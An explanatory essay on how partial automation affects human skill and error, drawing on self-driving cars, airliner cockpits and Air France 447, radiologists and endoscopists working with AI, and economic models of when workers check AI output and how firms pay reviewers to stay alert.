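The results for human drivers, partial automation and driverless cars should not be plotted on the same curve. Partial automation makes no clear difference to the crash rate, and removing the driver prevents two thirds of crashes, but together these results are not good evidence that partial automation is the wrong level to choose.

The cars with partial automation were early designs on motorways, while the driverless cars were newer, used different software and drove on city streets. Waymo's record shows how well its software drives compared with the average person, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. It doesn't measure what those people would have forgotten if a machine had done most of their driving. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), partial automation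 has different risks, because supervision is monotonous and drivers trust the system too much.

A fairer test would compare the same software on the same streets, with and without a person supervising it. Waymo has nearly the right data. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 Waymo crashes as serious enough to report, and 25 of them happened under human supervision. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders can't turn the 25 crashes into a rate. Even with the miles, the comparison would be between test drivers supervising software in development and finished software driving alone. (The 25 crashes are also a reminder that Waymo skipped the middle for its customers but not for its own staff.)

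Waymo hasn't removed people entirely either, because remote staff can help when the software can't determine what a car should do. This makes a driverless taxi closer to near-exit than to full automation. Remote staff may keep their skills better than a driver in reserve would, since one person can serve many cars and deal with unusual situations all day. Steve Waldman suggested this remedy in a comment on Macroresilience's 2013 essay *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, using the example of one pilot responsible for 50 drones. Frequent practice wouldn't help with situation awareness, though, because the remote worker hasn't watched the events that led up to each problem.

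### Why airliners are so safe

Airliners are hard to reconcile with the cliff-edge principle. Computers do most of the flying while two pilots supervise, the arrangement Young and Stanton warn against. Yet the International Air Transport Association counted only seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

Young and Stanton mention a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry, which argued that cockpit automation had already passed its best level. Airlines have added a great deal of automation since then, and flying has become much safer. Some of that improvement came from better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control, so the safety record doesn't prove that pilots understand their aircraft as well as they used to. But it shows that a system can stay partly automated for decades and be very safe.

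The Macroresilience essay cautions against trusting a good record because, as Bainbridge also worried, the skills of the first operators may hide a problem that appears only with their successors. The essay adds that returning to the old system at that point would make things worse, because the new operators have never used it.

This is plausible in general, but the effect has had time to appear in aviation. The Airbus A320, whose computers interpret the pilot's control inputs, entered service in 1988. A pilot who joined an airline that year at 25 would now be 63. Most of today's airline pilots have therefore spent much or all of their careers in highly automated cockpits, without an obvious rise in accidents. They do still learn to fly by hand in small aircraft, however, and other industries may lose that kind of manual practice.

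### Air France 447 and the skills that fade

Pilots can still lose their understanding of a situation very quickly. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The autopilot switched off because it no longer had reliable speed readings. One of the two pilots at the controls raised the nose until the wings could no longer support the aircraft, a condition called a stall. The speed readings returned within about a minute and a stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. Young and Stanton attribute the accident to a mismatch between how the crew understood the situation and how the automated systems represented it.

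The collapse was sudden, but that isn't evidence of a threshold in the automation share. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same type of aircraft, with the same automation, and had flown on safely. A higher automation share might make such a collapse gradually more likely, in which case the human error hazard would be smooth even if every collapse happens in seconds.

The accident also fits Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots keep their skill at steering by hand better than their ability to keep track of the flight. Airlines that respond to automation only by having pilots steer by hand more often may therefore be training the skill that least needs practice. However, the Air France pilot also steered roughly, at a high altitude where airline pilots rarely fly by hand.

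If different skills fade at different rates, a pilot doesn't have a single hazard curve. As automation increases, the chance of a steering error could stay nearly flat while the chance of misreading the situation rises steeply, and averaging the two would misrepresent both.

### What training, selection and a second pilot change

Norman says pilots cope better than drivers because they are highly trained and, at cruising altitude, have minutes to solve a problem, while a driver may have a fraction of a second. Pilots can still lose track of a situation, but the extra time gives them a chance to recover before anybody gets hurt.

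Training probably changes the shape of the hazard curve as well as its height. Airline pilots regularly practise failures in a simulator, which replaces some of the experience that automation takes away. In the insurance example, the equivalent would be giving clerks a batch of ordinary claims every few months so that they kept their understanding at a higher automation share. The benefit depends on what is practised, because rehearsing an expected engine failure won't necessarily prepare a crew for an unexpected one.

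Selection works differently, by removing the people who would make the most errors. Almost any adult can get a driving licence, and some drive drunk, while pilots have to pass medical checks and repeated tests of skill. Selection also makes pilots more alike, so if individuals have thresholds, averaging should blur them less for pilots than for drivers.

A second pilot catches errors that the first one misses, but the hazard then rises by a larger factor if both pilots stop understanding the flight. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pilot misses 1 in 100 dangerous developments when they understand the flight and 10 in 100 when they don't. If the two pilots' mistakes are independent, the pair misses 1 in 10,000 when both understand the flight and 1 in 100 when neither does. Two pilots are much safer than one in either state, but losing understanding makes the hazard 100 times higher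 for the pair, compared with 10 times higher for a single pilot. An airline with a good record might therefore be closer to trouble than we would infer from its record.

Two pilots' mistakes aren't independent in practice, because both pilots look at the same displays and depend on the same automation. The captain of Air France 447 was resting when the autopilot switched off. He came back to the cockpit while the aircraft was falling, but the three pilots still didn't identify the stall in time.

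### Flying with fewer pilots

Some manufacturers and airlines want to fly with fewer pilots. One proposal would keep two pilots for take-off and landing but let one rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. A more ambitious proposal would have one pilot for the whole flight. Both would move aviation towards near-exit, with one person supervising a machine that does nearly everything.

Removing one of two pilots is attractive because it saves a salary or lets a long flight carry fewer relief pilots, but removing the last pilot requires a machine that can handle every emergency. In the insurance example, a similarly expensive last step made near-exit the best choice, though only narrowly. However, the insurer's errors cost $1,000 each, while an airline's error can kill hundreds of people.

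Reducing the crew also raises the hazard, even if the automation stays the same. With the invented numbers above, a pilot alone misses 1 in 100 dangerous developments even when they understand the flight, the same rate as two pilots who have both lost track of it. New technology would have to catch nearly everything the second pilot catches now, without misleading the remaining pilot in some new way.

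The EU Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of both proposals and published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with present cockpit designs, nobody could adequately show that flying with one pilot in the cruise was as safe as flying with two. The lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and would have no one to check their decisions. In an emergency, the resting pilot would have to work out what was going on, like the driver reading a magazine, but would first have to wake up and reach the cockpit.

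Young and Stanton's principle would rule out reduced crews because they are another intermediate stage of automation. Young and Stanton note that some plans in aviation go straight to full autonomy because their designers consider it simpler than keeping a person involved. No airline is close to doing that with passengers. In late 2026, large passenger jets still fly with at least two pilots.

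## Doctors working with AI: shared cases, divided cases and lost practice

None of the car or airliner studies changed only the human role. Medical researchers can come closer, because they can show the same X-ray to a doctor with and without an AI system's opinion. In the main insurance example, each claim went to either a clerk or the machine. A hospital can divide its cases in the same way, but it can also have a doctor and an AI system share every case.

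### Radiologists who see an AI system's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, so the task was close to their normal job. They saw the X-ray in every case, and in some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimate of how likely each finding was, or both. They then gave their own estimates and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight of them read the same X-rays both with and without the AI's estimates.

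Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the correct answers. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

The AI was a 2019 algorithm that worked from the image alone, and it was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18 percent closer to the AI's and took 4 percent longer per patient, but they didn't become more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they had useful information to add. A statistically ideal combination of their judgement with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them.

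Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The radiologists improved when the AI estimated that the chance of a finding was near zero. They got worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range, and when they had been confident without the AI that the finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise their beliefs:

log(odds with AI) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds without AI)

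The odds are the chance that the finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its estimate is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to the reasoner's own reading. For the radiologists, b was only 0.26 and d was 0.88.

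Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20 percent, and the AI then gives an estimate that is eight times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If all of that evidence is new, the chance should rise to 67 percent. With the values fitted to the radiologists, it rises only to about 34 percent.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it can't by itself make a radiologist's estimates worse, because they still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same image they had examined. If a faint shadow leads the AI to put a rare finding at 30 percent, a radiologist who has already examined the shadow and judged it harmless should learn little from this, but may take it as a new reason to worry. When the AI's estimate was between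 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

In about 22 percent of readings, this mistake would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI's help increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In the 25 percent where the model predicts a clear benefit, the help reduced the error by nearly 10 points. In the rest, radiologists could move in the right direction but too far, and the error rose by about 3 points. Averaged over all readings, the AI's help barely changed the error.

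### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the cost of the AI's estimate at zero.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best division of cases between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of missing a case. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI should decide alone when it estimates a near-zero probability of opacity, because it was more accurate on those cases than radiologists were with its help. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate division makes fewer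 costly errors and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

Most cases are therefore either fully automated or not automated at all, while the hospital as a whole ends up about half automated. An organisation can have an interior optimum even if its people and machines never work together on the same task.

The calculation assumes that radiologists stay as good as they are now. Under the best division, they would mostly see X-rays that the AI can't classify confidently and lose many of the plainly normal ones, much as Bainbridge's operators lost the easy parts of their job. The radiologists in the experiment still saw a normal mix of patients at work, so their results don't show how well they would read after years of such a caseload. They were also new to the AI, and better training might make sharing cases with it more worthwhile.

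### When double-counting makes removal the best policy

The economic model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses double-counting to derive a rule for when to remove the doctor. It treats the truth about a patient as a number to estimate from many small pieces of evidence. The doctor and the AI each have some of these pieces, and λ is the share of the AI's pieces that the doctor already has.

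The model measures the amount of evidence by its precision, which is higher when estimates based on it are less scattered. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows before seeing the patient, τH the precision of the doctor's evidence and τA that of the AI's. The average squared error is then

doctor alone: 1/(τ₀ + τH)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τA)

doctor with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

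In the last line, 1/T is the error the doctor would make if none of the evidence overlapped. The rest is the penalty for overlap, partly because the AI adds less that is new and partly because the doctor counts the shared evidence twice. The AI alone does better than the doctor with AI when

2λτA(τ₀ + τA) > τH(τ₀ + τH + τA)

As the AI improves, the left side grows with the square of its precision, while the right side grows only in proportion to it. A good enough AI therefore always crosses the line, which happens at

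τA = [τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH))]/(4λ)

As the AI improves, the doctor has less evidence to add but still gives too much weight to the evidence they both have. Eventually the harm from this double-counting outweighs the benefit of the doctor's extra evidence.

If τ₀ and τH are both 1 and the doctor already has half of the AI's evidence, the threshold is about 1.41. The AI should therefore take over once its precision is 41 percent higher than the doctor's. At that point, the AI alone and the doctor with AI both have an average squared error of 0.414, compared with 0.5 for the doctor alone.

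An ideal reasoner with the same evidence would have an error of 0.393. They could always ignore their own evidence and copy the AI, so they can't do worse than the AI alone, and they do better whenever they have evidence it lacks. Removing them therefore never improves accuracy, though it can be worth doing to save money. In the radiology calculation, the AI should decide 21 percent of cases alone even if the radiologists reason perfectly and a miss costs $10,000, because the radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases and there is no point in paying for their time.

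At the threshold, the best policy jumps from having the doctor decide every case to having the doctor decide none. The doctor knows the same amount on both sides of it, and average error doesn't jump, because the switch happens where the two error curves cross. By contrast, in the insurance example with a step, the best policy changed because the clerks' errors jumped.

A weak AI can also do harm from the day it arrives. In the same example, if the doctor has 60 percent of the AI's evidence, a hospital should withhold the AI's opinion until its precision reaches 0.4, show it to doctors from 0.4 to about 1.21, and use the AI alone after that. A hospital that introduced the AI too early would see its doctors' errors rise and might conclude that the doctors were losing their skills. If the doctor has more than 75 percent of the AI's evidence, the hospital should never show doctors the AI's opinion,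 and should switch from doctors to the AI as soon as the AI is more precise.

A real hospital can't use the formula to decide when to dismiss its radiologists, because the doctor in the model gives the AI's evidence full weight, while the radiologists in the experiment gave it about a quarter. The paper also concludes that automation must eventually become the better choice if people don't learn to use AI better, but this assumes that the AI keeps gaining evidence. In the model, the AI can use only the evidence it has access to, such as images and records, so it may run out of new evidence before it reaches the threshold if doctors learn a lot from examining patients in person.

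### Breast screening with fewer readings

Doctors and AI successfully shared the work of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial included 105,915 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the higher-risk ones, and the software also helped them spot suspicious areas.

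Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Using one reader instead of two for every mammogram would have cut reading by 50 percent, so nearly nine in ten mammograms must have gone to a single radiologist.

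The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12 percent difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

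These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the detection percentages, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, and others might have grown too slowly to cause harm, so the rise in detection probably overstates the benefit to patients.

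Partial automation probably worked here because the AI mostly replaced the second opinion on low-risk mammograms, where it was least likely to matter. At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the radiologists kept practising on ordinary images as well as suspicious ones. A fixed rule set how many people read each image, and this part of the system works even if radiologists are bad at weighing the AI's opinion against their own.

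The results are compatible with those from the chest X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether one radiologist does better with AI, while the Swedish trial compared two whole screening processes, one of which used nearly twice as many readings as the other. The trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from that of highlighting suspicious areas. It also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it shows that replacing 44 percent of the readings was better than replacing none, but not that it was better than replacing all of them. The researchers didn't test whether the radiologists who used AI had become worse at reading without it.

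### Colonoscopy before and after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors perform without AI after becoming used to it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and turned it on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

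The study covers 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A detection rate isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have them, the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients per hundred.

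The patients examined before and after the software arrived may not have been equally likely to have adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the software was introduced. The centres filled the free places with people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline in detection, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

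The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI had made doctors worse at unaided work, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefits by comparing it with doctors who had already declined in this way. A change in the patients would be a simpler explanation for the low detection rates both with and without AI.

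Even if the decline was real, forgetting probably didn't cause it. Physical skills usually take months of complete disuse to fade, and these doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. Such a change in attention might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

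Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argue that doctors may sensibly shift their effort to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one part. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice without it. But the Polish doctors already had frequent days without AI, so if the decline was real, such practice didn't prevent it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

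### Later studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

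| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but by then they were seeing fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom they found fewer polyps. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

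For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, though the two studies' intervals overlap. A moderate decline is still possible, and a decline limited to very small growths wouldn't appear in the Norwegian data.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in detection rates for colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved.

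Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the same study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. If so, the patients were imperfectly matched, which also weakens the study's evidence that doctors kept their skills.

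### Whether two time points can show a step

The Polish study measured doctors' unaided detection at two levels of automation, no AI use and AI use in about 53 percent of colonoscopies. The data can't distinguish a smooth model from a threshold model, because a straight line and a step anywhere between the two levels would both fit.

More frequent measurements over the same six months wouldn't have shown whether detection declined smoothly or at a threshold. AI use rose suddenly in December 2021, so a sudden drop in detection that month could have occurred even if detection fell in exact proportion to AI use. Finding a threshold in the automation share would require measurements at several shares, for example from centres that used AI on a tenth, a quarter and half of their days.

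The Norwegian study has three phases but only two levels of automation, because doctors went from no AI to regular use and back. It is better suited to showing whether a loss persists after the AI is gone. The averages could have masked a brief loss, since most of the doctors did dozens or hundreds of colonoscopies in the last phase.

A doctor who uses this software every day still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove. If understanding collapses at some level of automation, the automation in all three colonoscopy studies may have been below that level.

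## Workers who decide whether to check the AI's output

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies mostly didn't choose when to use AI, and they had to examine the patient either way. Office workers often have more freedom. Someone with an AI assistant can write a report without it, have the AI write the report and check it carefully, or send the AI's version unread, and the employer may see only the report.

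*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how workers decide whether to check the AI's output. In the model, two almost identical workers can end up working in very different ways, although neither has lost any understanding of the task.

### Why the choice is all or nothing

The worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate, d, and how much effort to put into checking each delegated task, s. Both run from 0 to 1. The worker succeeds at a task with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Checking catches an AI mistake with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the task from scratch. The chance of success is

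p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The first term covers tasks done by hand, the second covers tasks the AI gets right, and the third covers AI mistakes that the worker catches and fixes. The worker's cost is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

where C_w is the cost of doing a task by hand, C_a is the cost of using the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking.

The worker gains something from each success, loses something from each failure, and subtracts the cost. Both formulas contain d but never d², so for any given checking effort the result is a straight line in d:

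U = g + f(s)d

Here g is what the worker gets from doing everything by hand, and f(s) is the extra they get from delegating. The worker first chooses the checking effort that maximizes f. If that maximum is positive, they delegate everything, because each additional delegated task helps as much as the last. If it is negative, they delegate nothing. The firm moves its whole order when one supplier becomes slightly cheaper for the same reason.

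### Six workers with slightly different abilities

In the paper's main example, workers succeed 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success instead of failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30 percent of the worker's effort cost. The AI is free to use, and checking with effort s costs s. The gain from delegating is then

f(s) = C_w − 1.4 + 0.35(10.5 − C_w)φ(s) − s

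Delegating without checking saves the worker C_w but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss of 1.4. The remaining terms are the benefit and cost of checking.

Workers also differ in how good they are at checking, which is measured by α. A worker who checks with effort s catches a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's mistakes. At full effort, a worker with an α of 0.1 catches 17 percent of them and one with an α of 1 catches 67 percent. The table applies these formulas to six workers.

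| Cost of a task by hand | Checking skill (α) | What the worker does once AI is available | Success rate with AI | Value to employer before AI | Value to employer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.1 | Everything by hand | 75% | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | Delegates everything, checks nothing | 65% | 7.05 | 4.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | Everything by hand | 75% | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | Delegates everything and checks it | 74% | 7.20 | 7.05 |
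| 1.0 | 1.0 | Delegates everything and checks it | 81% | 7.20 | 8.78 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | Delegates everything and checks it | 74% | 6.30 | 6.91 |

The first two workers are nearly the same, but the second finds the task slightly more tiring, which is enough to make delegating without checking attractive. The employer loses almost a third of the value of that person's work. If the employer requires a value of at least 6.4, as in the paper's example, the second worker no longer meets the standard. The last worker, who is slow at the task but decent at checking, now does.

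The third and fourth workers show that better checking skill can also leave the employer slightly worse off. Raising α from 0.35 to 0.36 makes checked delegation worthwhile for the worker, whose checking effort jumps from 0 to 0.76. But the worker catches only 35 percent of the AI's mistakes, and the employer doesn't benefit until α reaches about 0.39.

A better AI can lead to worse results. If its success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, the first worker also stops working by hand and checks nothing. That worker's success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent, and their value to the employer drops from 7.11 to 6.20.

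These workers choose sensibly for themselves but badly for the employer, because they lose less from a failure than the employer does and bear all of their own effort. If worker and employer had the same interests, access to AI could never make the outcome worse in this model.

The second worker's p_w stays at 75 percent throughout, and they could do the task as well as ever if they tried, even though they would look in the employer's records like someone who had suddenly stopped understanding the job. The model leaves out any skill they might lose by delegating every day.

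### What happens when the line bends

Huang and colleagues also consider workers who find heavy delegation increasingly awkward, for example because it disrupts their routine. They subtract δd² from the worker's utility. The worker then delegates nothing if f is negative, everything if f is at least 2δ, and a share f/(2δ) in between.

With their δ of 0.1, the second worker in the table delegates half of the tasks instead of all of them, and is worth 5.98 to the employer. Delegation now rises steeply instead of jumping, so a worker who never checks goes from delegating nothing to everything as the cost of doing a task by hand rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

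Huang and colleagues conclude that their main results survive. The conflict between worker and employer does, but the suddenness is less certain. If δ were 1 instead of 0.1, the same worker would delegate only 5 percent of the tasks, and the ramp would stretch from a cost of 1.4 to one of 3.4. The shape therefore depends on the size of this awkwardness, and Huang and colleagues chose 0.1 only as an illustration.

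Tasks that vary in difficulty should also smooth the switch, because a worker might delegate the hard ones first. Huang and colleagues find some smoothing when they average over difficulty. In their example, though, the effort of working by hand and the AI's disadvantage both grow in proportion to difficulty, so a worker who never checks still switches on every task at once. If the two did not scale together, the worker would switch on some tasks before others.

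The paper includes one calculation with real data, for a clinician in the chest X-ray experiment. On 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on every finding 17 times alone and 15 times with the AI, while the AI alone matched them 14 times. The fitted model implies that this clinician should ignore the AI, but a gap of two cases is very weak evidence. The clinician also took longer with the AI, so the researchers had to subtract an estimate of the time spent entering data. The calculation shows how someone could apply the model, but it doesn't test whether real workers switch suddenly.

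### Why alertness gets more expensive

An employer could try to solve the problem by paying for good results. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this gets harder as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, reviewing output that is almost always correct takes hard work for very little gain, so the pay needed to keep reviewers alert rises sharply.

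*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, shows how fast pay has to rise as the AI improves. Let p now be the chance that the AI is wrong, e the reviewer's effort, and q(e) the chance that the reviewer catches a mistake. The final result is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the firm pays R for each correct result, each extra unit of effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by about R·p·q′(e), and they add effort until this equals the cost of the extra unit. When p falls by half, R has to double to keep effort the same.

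The paper proves that if pay is linear in the number of correct results, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For more complicated schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month or for agreeing with other reviewers, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, provided workers don't mind risk. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. A more complicated scheme might therefore cost much less than a linear one, although the proof doesn't provide such a scheme.

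The effect on a firm can be large. In an invented example, each error costs the firm $1,000, and catching a share e of the AI's mistakes costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars in effort, so catching every mistake costs the reviewer only 50 cents. The table shows the firm's cheapest policy if it can pay only for correct results.

| AI error rate | Cheapest policy | Errors that get through | Total cost per task |
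|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pay $10 per correct result, full checking | 0 | $10 |
| 5% | Pay $20 per correct result, full checking | 0 | $20 |
| 3% | Pay nothing for checking | 3% | $30 |
| 1% | Pay nothing for checking | 1% | $10 |

An AI that is wrong 3 percent of the time costs this firm three times as much as one that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Nearly all of the change in the firm's policy happens as the AI's error rate falls from 3.3 to 3.1 percent. Over that range, the firm goes from paying for full effort to paying for none, and the share of wrong results rises from 0 to 3.1 percent. The curve is technically smooth, and the reviewers understand the work well at both ends.

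The proofs depend heavily on the assumption that pay can never be negative. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the firm could fine reviewers, it could pay them 50 cents per task and fine them $100 for each error that got through. A reviewer would then make full effort, and the firm would save nearly all of the $10. Few people would accept such a job, since even careful reviewers miss things. But doctors and engineers who can lose their licences for negligence face a similar penalty, so the paradox should be milder in professions like theirs.

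### Planted errors and other remedies

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm secretly give the reviewer a wrong AI answer on a share ρ of tasks and pay a bonus b whenever the reviewer corrects one of these. The reviewer's effort then depends on ρ and b, and no longer on how often the AI fails by itself.

In the invented example, the firm could plant errors in 5 percent of tasks and pay $20 for each one caught. The reviewer would make full effort, and the firm would pay $1 per task on average, plus the cost of preparing the errors. This is cheaper than every policy in the table. As the AI improved, the firm would keep paying for full effort until the AI was wrong on only 2 tasks in a thousand, and would then gradually pay for less effort, so the near-step would disappear too.

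This works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers in realistic ways or reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. They tested their full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, on existing survey and protein data with simulated reviewers. Its estimates were as precise as those of the alternatives, for about 80 percent less money on the survey data and about 70 percent less on the protein data. Because the reviewers were simulated, these savings depend on the assumption that people respond to bonuses as the model predicts.

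The firm can also use planted errors to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which it needs to know when deciding whether to keep them. But a bonus can't help a reviewer who looks carefully and still doesn't see the mistake. The payment model assumes that full effort catches every mistake, so it accounts for attention but not for lost understanding.

Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for the checking itself, if the employer can observe it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, a worker whose tasks cost 1.5 to do by hand would start checking at an α of 0.127 instead of 0.159. The second worker in the earlier table, with an α of 0.1, would still check nothing. The effort an employer observes can also involve no real checking, as with Bainbridge's operators, who filled in a log without noticing the numbers.

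According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon advise preferring an AI system whose weak spots are predictable. Suppose one system is wrong on 1 percent of all tasks, while another has the same average error rate but makes all its errors in a known tenth of the work, where it is wrong on 10 percent of tasks. Using results-based pay to get workers to check fully would cost the firm $100 per task with the first system. With the second, it would cost $10 per task on the known tenth, or an average of $1 across all tasks.

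### When firms choose weaker AI or less careful work

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans ask whether a firm should give the final decision to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices may suit the firm better, but a person who expects to be overruled has little reason to study the options, so better AI can be bad for the firm. They show that a firm that needs human effort is more likely to leave the decision to the person, invest less in the AI's reliability, and accept an AI that may be biased.

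An article from Stanford describes a result the researchers call antagonistic AI, in which an employee may work harder if the AI tends to recommend things they dislike, because they need good arguments to choose something else. In the article's example, a biased hiring manager reads every application to overrule an unbiased system. The firm gets more effort, but the manager uses that effort to keep hiring the same kind of people.

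There is some evidence that people relax when AI is good. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters each evaluated 44 job applications. Those with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That may be sensible if confident predictions are usually right. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, as the radiologists did, so someone can underuse an AI's information and still work less because of it.

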